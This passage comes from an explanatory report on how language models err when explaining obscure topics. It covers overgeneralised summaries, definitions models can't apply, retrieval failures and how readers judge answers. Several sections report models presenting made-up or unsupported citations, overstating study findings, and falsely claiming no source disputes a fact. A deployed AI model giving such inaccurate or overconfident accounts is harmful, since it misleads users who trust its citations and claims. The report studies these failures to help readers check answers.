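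Denying that a disagreement exists is a more serious error. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5 4B gave Marilyn Monroe's date of death as 5 August 1962 and noted that some biographies suggest 4 August. With reasoning, it gave only 5 August and added that no reputable source reports a different date. But reasoning helped most of the larger models, and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points.

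### Drawing conclusions that are too broad

A model can also overstate a finding when it has the original text in front of it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the papers they summarised, which came from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

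- described a whole category instead of the people or things studied, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- used the present tense, which extends a result beyond the sample
- recommended an action

For example, one trial found that dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for these patients, leaving out the doses, the length of the trial and the comparison with a placebo.

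The next table shows how many texts contained a broad conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and the summaries that newer models wrote of them.

| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
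| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these models' summaries broader. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they didn't test this. They also conclude that Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. This is weak evidence of a difference between developers' models, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was only one point below that of ChatGPT-4.5, which did differ significantly.

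People who summarise research for a living can avoid the problem. The researchers also had expert summaries of 100 medical articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and these were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds that a model's summary contained a broad conclusion were almost five times the odds for an expert's. However, these experts write for other specialists, and university press offices might do worse.

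The study measured wording, not whether each broad conclusion was justified. It counted a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as overstatement, although this may mislead few readers. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

The models were given the papers, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their overstatements, but training might. Peters and Chin-Yee note that people who rate answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, and that scientists and journalists often overstate findings in the text that models learn from. If the second explanation is right, models could be especially likely to overstate famous findings when explaining them from memory, because so many people have restated those findings without their limits. The experiment doesn't test this, since it didn't compare famous findings with obscure ones.

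### Defining a concept but failing to use it

A model can give a correct textbook explanation of a concept without being able to apply it. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly hid the poverty of the Russian countryside. Their argument starts from how exams work for people. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions are enough to reveal it. In their notation, an interpretation f labels each possible example 1 if it fits the concept and 0 if it doesn't,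 and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions for which the following holds for every interpretation f that a person might have:

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Suppose a set of questions is chosen so that any person who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept. A model might interpret the concept in a way no person would, so it could answer the same questions correctly and still get other examples wrong. If so, a high score on a human exam is weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person.

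To test this, the researchers had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94% of the definitions right. For each concept a model defined correctly, it then had to decide whether examples fitted, produce its own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

| Model | Examples classified wrongly | Failed to produce an example | Failed to edit an example |
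|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The published classification rates are twice as high because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled them so that random guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this scaling for making the results harder to interpret. The post halves the rates in all three columns, but the researchers had doubled only the classification rates, so its figures for producing and editing examples are too low.

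Its other objections are stronger. Students also memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove that a person understands a concept. The study has no human scores, only examples of mistakes that the researchers believe a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address the first of these objections by simulating a stricter test, which a model passes only if it also classifies several examples correctly. Models that passed this test gave only modestly more reliable answers afterwards.

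Some of the failures may also arise because models process text as tokens and can learn only indirectly how words sound. This could explain trouble with writing a rhyme or a line of seven syllables, but not mistakes about game theory.

The models sometimes contradicted themselves. In a separate test, each model produced an example intended either to fit a concept or not to fit it, then judged whether the example fit without being told which was intended. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted the intended label about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. But the reasoning model did worse when each model graded answers to questions it had written. There, o3-mini's verdicts were wrong about 33% of the time and GPT-4o's about 23%.

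Whether such failures show a lack of understanding depends partly on what "understanding" means. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language researchers surveyed in 2022 were about evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. It matters more to readers of an explanation that these older models could define a concept correctly and still give a wrong example of it. A correct definition was therefore poor evidence that the example was right.

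### Giving the wrong reason

Explaining a fact often means giving the reason for it, and that reason may not be written down anywhere. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) contains 15,000 questions about such reasons. One is why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. A model is marked correct if it answers that An is not a South Korean citizen, that An was born in 2003, after Choi took office in 1979, or that Choi did not become president through a public election.

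The researchers based the questions on general rules, such as the conditions under which a traveller doesn't need a visa. They filled in the names of real people, places and events from Wikidata, and annotators added other valid reasons. The researchers then divided the questions into two equal groups by the number of Wikidata statements about their subjects. Both groups used the same rules, so they required equally hard reasoning and differed mainly in how well known their subjects were.

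| Model | Correct, obscure subjects | Correct, prominent subjects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.9% | 68.5% | 0.6 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.1% | 60.5% | 3.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 46.2% | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2% | 43.4% | 4.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 41.6% | 0.7 points |

All five models did slightly worse on obscure subjects. With about 7,500 questions in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of around 1.5 points, so the results for o3 and DeepSeek show no clear effect of prominence. The effect on the other three is probably real but small, especially compared with the 24-point drop in GPT-5's precision between well-known and obscure rivers. Even o3 got almost a third of the questions about prominent subjects wrong, so obscurity can't explain most of its errors.

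Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right. GPT-4o checked each answer against a list of reasons, and the annotators could have left out valid ones. This would lower the scores in both groups, so it matters less for the comparison between them. The questions also require only a few basic facts, such as a person's citizenship or year of birth. Prominence might matter more for a question that requires many facts, such as one about the causes of a war.

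Prominence had a clearer effect on the details surrounding the reason. Toroghi and colleagues checked the individual claims in answers that gave a correct reason. Every model's answers included unsupported claims, and the problem was worse for obscure subjects. They also found that fewer than half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were correct, even though their wording was the most similar to the reference answers.

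### Getting easy questions wrong occasionally

A model that can answer a question may still get it wrong on some attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google, measured how often this happens on tasks that most people find easy. It used 544 prompts in 136 groups, each with four closely related versions of a task. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Other tasks involve simple arithmetic, everyday physics or following strict instructions about the wording of an answer.

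The top five of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. A stricter measure gave a model credit for a group only if it was right on every repeated attempt at every related version. On that measure, the five models averaged 85.8%, and the best score was 92.4%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies the leader as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

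When one success per group was enough, all five models scored 100%. They evidently had the ability each group required but didn't always use it successfully. Small error rates add up quickly under the stricter measure. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

These figures don't measure how often a model makes mistakes when it explains a well-known topic. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and ordinary explanations rarely depend on it. Kelly and colleagues also built each group around a prompt that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts, and chose prompts for which a failure would look absurd. Current models are therefore probably more reliable on a typical easy question than on these. But the test shows that even the strongest models can answer a question correctly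 and later get the same question wrong.

### Repeating popular misconceptions

Models have many chances to learn a false belief that is widespread. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced the best-known test of this problem, TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, for example about health or the law. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. One explanation is that larger models had learned their training text more thoroughly, including its popular falsehoods.

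These results are from before ChatGPT, when models had much less of the later training that now shapes their answers. The questions have also been public for five years, so a model might score highly today only because it has learned the answers. TruthfulQA is therefore poor evidence about how often current models repeat misconceptions. A better test would use misconceptions that no public test has covered, and compare how many documents repeat each one with how many correct it.

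Misconceptions can be harder to detect than occasional slips. A slip will often disappear if someone asks the question again, but a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it every time with high confidence.

### Which errors does more writing reduce?

When people have written more about a subject, a model should lack fewer facts and so invent fewer details to fill the gaps. Whether more writing makes its answers more or less one-sided depends on what people write. Pan and colleagues counted the web documents that supported each version of a disputed fact, then estimated how the models' answers varied with the two counts. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in one count, with the other held constant.

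| More documents supporting | Both versions | Only one version | Neither, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the more common version | −4 points | +14 points | −10 points |
| the less common version | +15 points | −15 points | no real change |

Documents that repeat the common version of a fact seem to help models learn that version, but not that it is disputed. Models are more likely to report both versions when more documents contain the less common one. These are correlations, and the researchers used a public collection of web pages because they couldn't see most of the models' training data. Still, the pattern would explain how a dispute about a famous subject can remain obscure.

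Misconceptions may work in a similar way. If so, more pages repeating a myth would make a model more likely to repeat it, and more pages correcting the myth would make it less likely to. Famous subjects also have more real associations for a model to confuse, such as Barack Obama's with Chicago.

Other errors depend less on how much people have written about a topic. The models in the potemkin study could already state almost all the definitions correctly, so more copies of them would have added little, although more worked examples might have helped. More writing about An Chang-ok would also do little for a model that can give An's date of birth but fails to connect it with the election. Models can overstate the findings of a paper they have just been given to summarize, and the leading models sometimes fail easy tasks that they can evidently do. Better training or more careful reasoning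 seems more likely to reduce these errors than more text about the subject.

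## Does web search fix explanations of obscure topics?

A model with a search tool can look up facts it never stored or can't recall. To explain the Pequonnock River this way, it has to write a suitable query, find a page about the right river, read it correctly and say only what the page supports. Any of these steps can fail, and a poor page can also mislead a model that would have answered correctly from memory.

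### When does looking things up help?

*When Not to Trust Language Models* measured how retrieved text affects GPT-3's accuracy on PopQA, its set of questions about popular and obscure subjects. For each question, a retriever (a program that finds relevant text) chose one paragraph from Wikipedia, which GPT-3 received along with the question. Accuracy rose by 7 percentage points overall. The paragraphs helped most with obscure subjects, but GPT-3 did as well or better without them on popular ones.

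The paragraph changed a wrong answer into a right one on 17% of the questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 10%, which gives the net gain of 7 points. The paper also reports how often the paragraph contained the answer in each case, and the next table is calculated from those figures.

| Paragraph | Share of questions | GPT-3 right without it | GPT-3 right with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| contained the answer | 42% | 51% | 84% |
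| lacked the answer | 58% | 22% | 10% |

A paragraph without the answer cut GPT-3's accuracy by about half, so the model must often have trusted the paragraph over a correct memory. If the percentages in the last column applied to every subject, and r were the share of paragraphs that contain the answer, then:

accuracy with retrieval = 0.84 × r + 0.10 × (1 − r)

Without retrieval, GPT-3 correctly answered 19% of the questions about the least popular subjects. Retrieval would improve on that even if only 12% of the retrieved paragraphs contained the answer. For subjects on which the model was already right 60% of the time, more than 68% of the paragraphs would have to contain it. The same retriever can therefore make answers about obscure subjects more accurate and answers about famous ones less accurate.

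The best method in the study used the retriever only for less popular subjects and had GPT-3 write its own background paragraph for the rest. It scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than the best method that used the same approach for every question.

*CRAG* (2024), a later test of retrieval, found the same pattern. GPT-4 Turbo's truthfulness score was 21% for head subjects, 11% for torso subjects and 8% for tail subjects. Simple retrieval changed these scores to about 17%, 18% and 14%. Retrieval nearly removed the difference between well-known and obscure subjects, but partly by making answers about the well-known ones worse.

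Newer systems do much better on short questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. About 3% of the test's questions contain mistakes, so there is little room for improvement. But each SimpleQA question has one short, undisputed answer, while a search for the facts in an explanation may find only some of them.

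### Finding the right page

A model has to recognise that it needs to search before it can write a query. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models gave more wrong answers about the real works and declined to answer more often about the invented ones. This fits the idea that half-familiar subjects are riskier than unfamiliar ones. A model might also skip a search because a name seems familiar, although Fan and colleagues didn't test that.

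The query then has to identify the right subject. The Pequonnock River in Connecticut is nearly 17 miles long. The Pequabuck, also in Connecticut, is about 19, and the Pequannock, in New Jersey, is about 20. If a search returned a page about one of the other two rivers, the length would still look plausible.

Identical names are a bigger problem than similar ones. In *LongTailQA*, Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) found that 8% to 30% of the questions about obscure subjects in three common tests, including PopQA, used a name that several subjects share. When they rewrote the questions to make clear which subject was meant, accuracy rose by up to 24.7%. Models with retrieval gained significantly more than models without it, probably because a clearer question also helps the retriever find the right page.

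Some of the models' weakness on obscure subjects in these tests therefore came from ambiguous questions. People ask such questions outside tests too, for example about "the Colorado River" without specifying which of the eight they mean. Retrieving more documents didn't improve the results. The models were highly accurate when given exactly the right documents, so their main difficulty was the irrelevant text retrieved with the useful text.

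A retriever may also miss a page that is in its collection. Many retrievers convert the query and each document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and return the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, tested whether such retrievers consistently overlook certain subjects. They took a large random sample of Wikidata entries that had English Wikipedia pages. For each subject, they used the opening paragraphs about related subjects as queries, and had the retriever rank the subject among 799 unrelated ones:

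retrieval score = queries that place the subject in the top 50 ÷ all queries for that subject

Contriever, one of the retrievers that had helped GPT-3 on PopQA, scored about 0.11 on average. Ranking the subjects at random would give 50 ÷ 800, or about 0.06.

Contriever's failure rate of nine in ten may not apply to ordinary searches, because the test queries didn't have to name the subject they were meant to find. For example, a paragraph about a church might serve as a query for Romanesque architecture. A search for "Pequonnock River length" names its subject, which gives the retriever much more help. The result matters more for the wider parts of an explanation, such as why towns along the river flood, where the most useful page may not be about the river.

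The failures were also systematic. A small program could partly predict a subject's score from its embedding alone, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 across the eight retrievers. A subject with a low score is hard to find with most related queries, so rewording the search may not help.

Taghavi and colleagues reduced the problem by adding background from Wikipedia to documents that mention hard-to-find subjects. On three tests, this raised a standard measure of ranking quality by an average of 3.4 points for the top five results and 4.5 points for the top ten. The method requires a reference work that covers the subject, and many obscure subjects have none. The researchers didn't sort subjects by prominence, so their results don't show that retrievers miss obscure subjects more often than famous ones.

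Matching exact words can help with a rare name. In the PopQA experiments, an older retriever that works this way did better than Contriever on the least popular subjects, although Contriever did better overall.

### Reading it correctly

A model can misread a page even when web search finds one on the right topic. A State of Connecticut fact sheet headed "Pequonnock River" gives a length of 2.92 miles, but this covers only one stretch that fails the state's standards for wildlife habitat. A model that missed the label for that stretch would report less than a fifth of the river's real length, and could cite an official source for the error.

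The sheet also gives the watershed's area as 23.43 square miles, whereas the Pequonnock River Initiative gives about 29. The two may draw the boundary differently, since the state's figure is for a numbered "sub-regional basin". A careful explanation would mention the definition or give both figures. In its list of towns along the river, the sheet mistakenly gives Newtown as "Newton", which is a city in Massachusetts. A model that copied the sheet would repeat the error.

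The Initiative's plan, a PDF of more than 100 pages, has more facts about the river, but a search result may show only a few lines of it. If a model can't open the rest, it may fill in missing facts from memory and still cite the plan.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

Fan and colleagues measured how often models do this. Their test, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Except in programming, the models must cite a source for each factual claim. A grader then looks for the source, reads its full text where possible, and checks whether it exists as described and whether it supports the claim.

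For example, one claim cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA as evidence that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". But according to the paper, the test's questions must have answers that don't change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

The next table shows the share of claims that failed either check. For programming, it shows the share of answers that used a software package or function that doesn't exist. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning switched on.

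| Subject | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Web search reduced the average failure rate by about 16 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by half for Opus 4.5. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.2's answers about law or Opus 4.5's answers about programming, where the small increases in failure rate could be due to chance.

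For research papers, Fan and colleagues also report how often claims failed each check. A claim fails overall if it fails either check, so subtracting the share of claims with a bad source from the overall failure rate gives the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them.

| Research papers | Source missing or wrongly described | Real source, claim unsupported | Passed both checks |
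|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the missing and misdescribed sources for both models. But almost half of GPT-5.2's claims still cited a real source that didn't support them, about the same share as without search. The share of its real sources that didn't support the claim fell from 66% to 49%, because many more of its sources were real. For Opus 4.5, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

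Claude Opus 4.5 may have done better than GPT partly because it chose sources that were easier to read. It cited encyclopedias significantly more often, while GPT more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. An encyclopedia is a reasonable source for a general explanation, but it may leave out the details of a particular study.

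An unsupported claim isn't always false. The grader rejected claims that a source supported only in part, and a true claim can have the wrong citation. The failure rates therefore show how often a reader who followed a citation would not find full support for the claim. In a check of about 120 claims from ten answers, the grader agreed with human judgements of whether a source supported a claim 88% of the time, while the two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

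Mistakes can also carry over from one answer to the next. Outside programming, failures became more common later in the conversation. Among seven models answering without search, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again in later ones. These figures don't cover models with search, but such a model could likewise repeat a poor source it found at the start.

Half of the questions about research came from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000, but the rates above combine the two groups. HalluHard therefore doesn't show whether search helps more with obscure papers. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may use their sources more accurately.

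### Recent events

Little reliable writing exists yet about a recent event, and the same is true of an obscure river. The model's training text may not mention the event, so the model may be unable to explain it from memory. But many more people look for information about the event than about the river, and false accounts may spread before anyone has checked them.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false claims and misleading images before and after it published articles on them. It listed more than 20 mistakes from before the articles appeared and six from afterwards. The table shows four of the cases in which at least one chatbot remained wrong.

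| Subject of the question | Wrong before the article | Still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fake image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro |
| Video of a march in September 2025, mistaken for one in May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
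| AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest | Grok | Grok |

A single reliable page may be enough to correct an answer when little else is available. Developers are unlikely to have retrained the models between the two rounds, so search is the most likely source of the corrections. But Full Fact had no comparison group of false claims that nobody had fact-checked, so other news coverage may have helped, and some answers may have changed by chance. Most of the mistakes involved images and videos, which may be harder to trace than written claims.

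A published correction doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Before one fact check was published, Grok falsely attributed a remark about Britain to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Afterwards, it made a different mistake, denying that he was the mayor, possibly because it was relying on old information.

Old information also caused errors on less dramatic topics. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated rules or figures as current, or applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. Outdated information is an especially likely problem for obscure subjects,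 because their best source may be old. The Pequonnock plan, for example, describes the river's water quality in the present tense but dates from 2011.

Search can also lead a model to answer when it would otherwise have declined. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims in August 2024 and again a year later, after they had gained live web search. The share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero. The share in which they repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, which implies that the share in which they rejected it also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%. The models had changed in other ways during that year, so search may not explain the whole increase.

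*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a later test. NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard to develop questions from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly rejected the stories and spread them uncritically less often than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. Because the tests used different questions, comparing their results doesn't show how much chatbots improved.

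### Depending on one page

Web search is most effective against errors that come from missing knowledge, including invented sources, but it can also introduce mistakes from the pages it finds. A wrong figure for a famous river will usually conflict with many other websites, while the first page a search finds about an obscure river may be the only one the model uses.

The encyclopedia article on the Pequonnock River gives the area of its drainage basin as 0.125 square miles, or 80 acres, but the Pequonnock River Initiative's figure is 29 square miles, more than 230 times as large. The article places the 80 acres at the head of the river, so the number may describe only a small part of the basin. The invented answer in the first section gave 80 square miles, which a model could get from this article by misreading the unit.

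Errors like this are hard to detect from the model's behaviour, because the model will keep giving the same answer if every search leads to the same article. The answer would also pass both of HalluHard's checks, because it cites a real source that supports it.

A second page helps only if its author didn't copy the first. The state's fact sheet and the Initiative's plan give areas that differ by more than 5 square miles, but either would be enough to show that 0.125 can't be the area of the whole basin. For a river without such documents, a model could carry out every step of the search correctly and still give the wrong figure.

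## How can a reader judge whether to trust an explanation?

Most people who ask a model about the Pequonnock River see only its answer, not the token probabilities and internal states that researchers use to find errors. They have to judge the answer by how it reads or spend time checking it.

### What the text reveals

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from its explanation alone. They gave 122 people 40 questions each, along with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities, which the participants didn't see. The table shows how well the participants' confidence and the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC, where 0.50 is chance).

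| Model | Questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they also thought the models were more accurate than they were.

In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. The readers' AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest responses.

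Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions, and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A reader who suspects an error in an explanation of an unfamiliar subject is therefore better off checking it than rejecting it.

Explanations can make wrong answers more persuasive. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers. Adding an explanation to the model's answer raised agreement from 67% to 78% when the answer was right, and from 78% to 83% when it was wrong.

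Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. Participants reached the right answer 30% of the time with the contradictory explanations and 17% with the others. A reader can compare an explanation's numbers in seconds, but most participants still accepted the wrong answer.

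An explanation can seem to contradict itself and still be correct. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight anything they doubted in biographies and in explanations of events and scientific topics. One person asked how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. If the text was about the Crab Nebula, both dates could be right, because people saw the supernova in 1054 and astronomers detected the pulsar it left behind in 1968. Participants also doubted very specific details and very vague passages. When they knew nothing about a subject, they tended to doubt the whole text rather than particular claims, so they had no obvious place to start checking.

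Regular use of a chatbot may not teach people when to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot that had secretly been told to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the always-right chatbot 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time, but this difference was not reliable.

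Chatbots don't usually argue for errors on purpose, and five conversations are far fewer than most users have. But people who ask about obscure subjects rarely get feedback either, so someone who accepts a wrong length for the Pequonnock River may never find out. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that when a chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right answer, while those who knew more about chatbots did better.

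### When the system expresses doubt

A chatbot can also warn readers when it is unsure. *I’m Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested such warnings with 404 people and eight medical questions. Participants could use any resources they liked, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. For two groups, half of the AI answers included an expression of doubt.

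| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without doubt | 81% | 64% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" on half of the answers | 75% | 73% |
| "It's not clear, but…" on half of the answers | 78% | 68% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

Only the first-person phrase produced a significant improvement over answers that expressed no doubt. The researchers had added the phrases at random, so people could not use them to tell which answers were wrong. The phrases may have made people more careful in general, since the group that saw the first-person phrase did almost as well on the answers without it (74%) as on those with it (76%). The group without AI answers also did well, mostly by searching the web, but the AI was easy to outperform because it was wrong half the time.

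A percentage is more precise than a phrase, but readers may disagree about what it means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence scores. Some thought a score meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and source labels had small effects on how people rated a chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether its answer was correct.

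Marking doubtful sentences shows readers where to start checking. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, gave 12 people AI answers about fictional company documents and asked them questions about the contents. The researchers had inserted errors into many of the answers, and participants could open the documents to check.

| Marking | Questions answered correctly |
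|---|---|
| None | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours, with reasons | 86.9% |

All three kinds of marking helped, but the differences between them could be due to chance. Participants tended to rank the versions with more information as more useful, even though adding reasons didn't raise their scores.

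The marks were unusually reliable because GPT-5 had the documents to compare the answers with. It flagged all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 correct ones. A program checking claims about an obscure river would have much less material to check them against. Wrong marks may also do harm. In a further test, participants scored 79% on answers with deliberately wrong marks and 90% on answers with the usual ones, although the questions also differed.

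Even accurate marking of uncertain passages can mislead readers who assume that the unmarked passages are correct. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that its own marking method may give a false claim a low uncertainty score if the model repeats the claim consistently.

Mei and colleagues built a system that groups doubtful passages, ranks them and suggests what to do about each. In a test with 18 people, it made checking more efficient than ordinary confidence marks did. Most readers don't have such a tool, so they have to decide for themselves what to check.

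### Estimating how much people have written

In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 947 said they checked some answers, 14 said they checked all of them and 39 said they checked none. Looking for more information online was one of the most common methods, and comparing several chatbots was one of the least common.

Models tend to do worse on subjects that less has been written about, so it helps to check how well documented a subject is. A reader can do a quick search for a full encyclopedia article, then for a second source whose author didn't copy the first. Wikipedia supported 74% of GPT-5's claims about the rivers with the most-read articles but only 50% of its claims about those with the least-read articles. These percentages give a rough starting estimate of accuracy, although they also reflect gaps in Wikipedia. Models may also leave out more facts about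 obscure subjects.

This check can't show whether a particular claim is correct. A famous person can have an obscure or disputed birth date, as Mother Teresa does. Search results can also make a subject look better documented than it is, because many pages may be copies or describe a different subject with the same name. The evidence for the check comes from measurements of models, and doesn't establish how much the check improves readers' judgements.

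### Checking the details first

A reader can start with names, numbers, dates and citations, which are quick to check against a source. A general statement, such as "the river shaped the region's economy", is harder to test and may be true of almost any river. A model is also more likely to lack the specific knowledge that details require.

Checking even a few claims can reveal a poor explanation. Suppose that a reader picks three at random from a long explanation:

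chance of finding at least one error = 1 − precision³

A reader who checks three claims in an explanation has an 88% chance of finding at least one error if half of the explanation's claims are right, and a 27% chance if 90% are right. If those two accuracy rates seemed equally likely before the check, finding no errors makes 90% about six times as likely as 50% (0.729 ÷ 0.125). These calculations assume that errors are independent and that a source can settle each claim.

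Checking only the details is a harder test than checking a random sample of claims, so one wrong date doesn't mean that half of the explanation is wrong. Details near the end may deserve more attention if the model wrote first about what it knew best, as GPT-4o probably did in the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied.

A reader checking a citation has to open the link and compare the article's title and authors with those cited, because an invented citation can link to a real but unrelated article.

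Correct details don't guarantee a correct explanation. A reader could confirm that the Medjerda flooded in 1973 and that it now runs through a canal, and still believe that the flood was the reason for the canal. To check the explanation, a reader also needs a source that states how the events are connected.

### Asking again

When a model lacks a fact, it may guess differently each time, so a reader can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This is a simple version of semantic entropy. Each attempt should use a new session, because a model that can see its first answer may repeat it. The question also shouldn't contain the claim being checked. "Where does Island Brook join the Pequonnock?" is a better test than "Does Island Brook join the Pequonnock in Monroe?"

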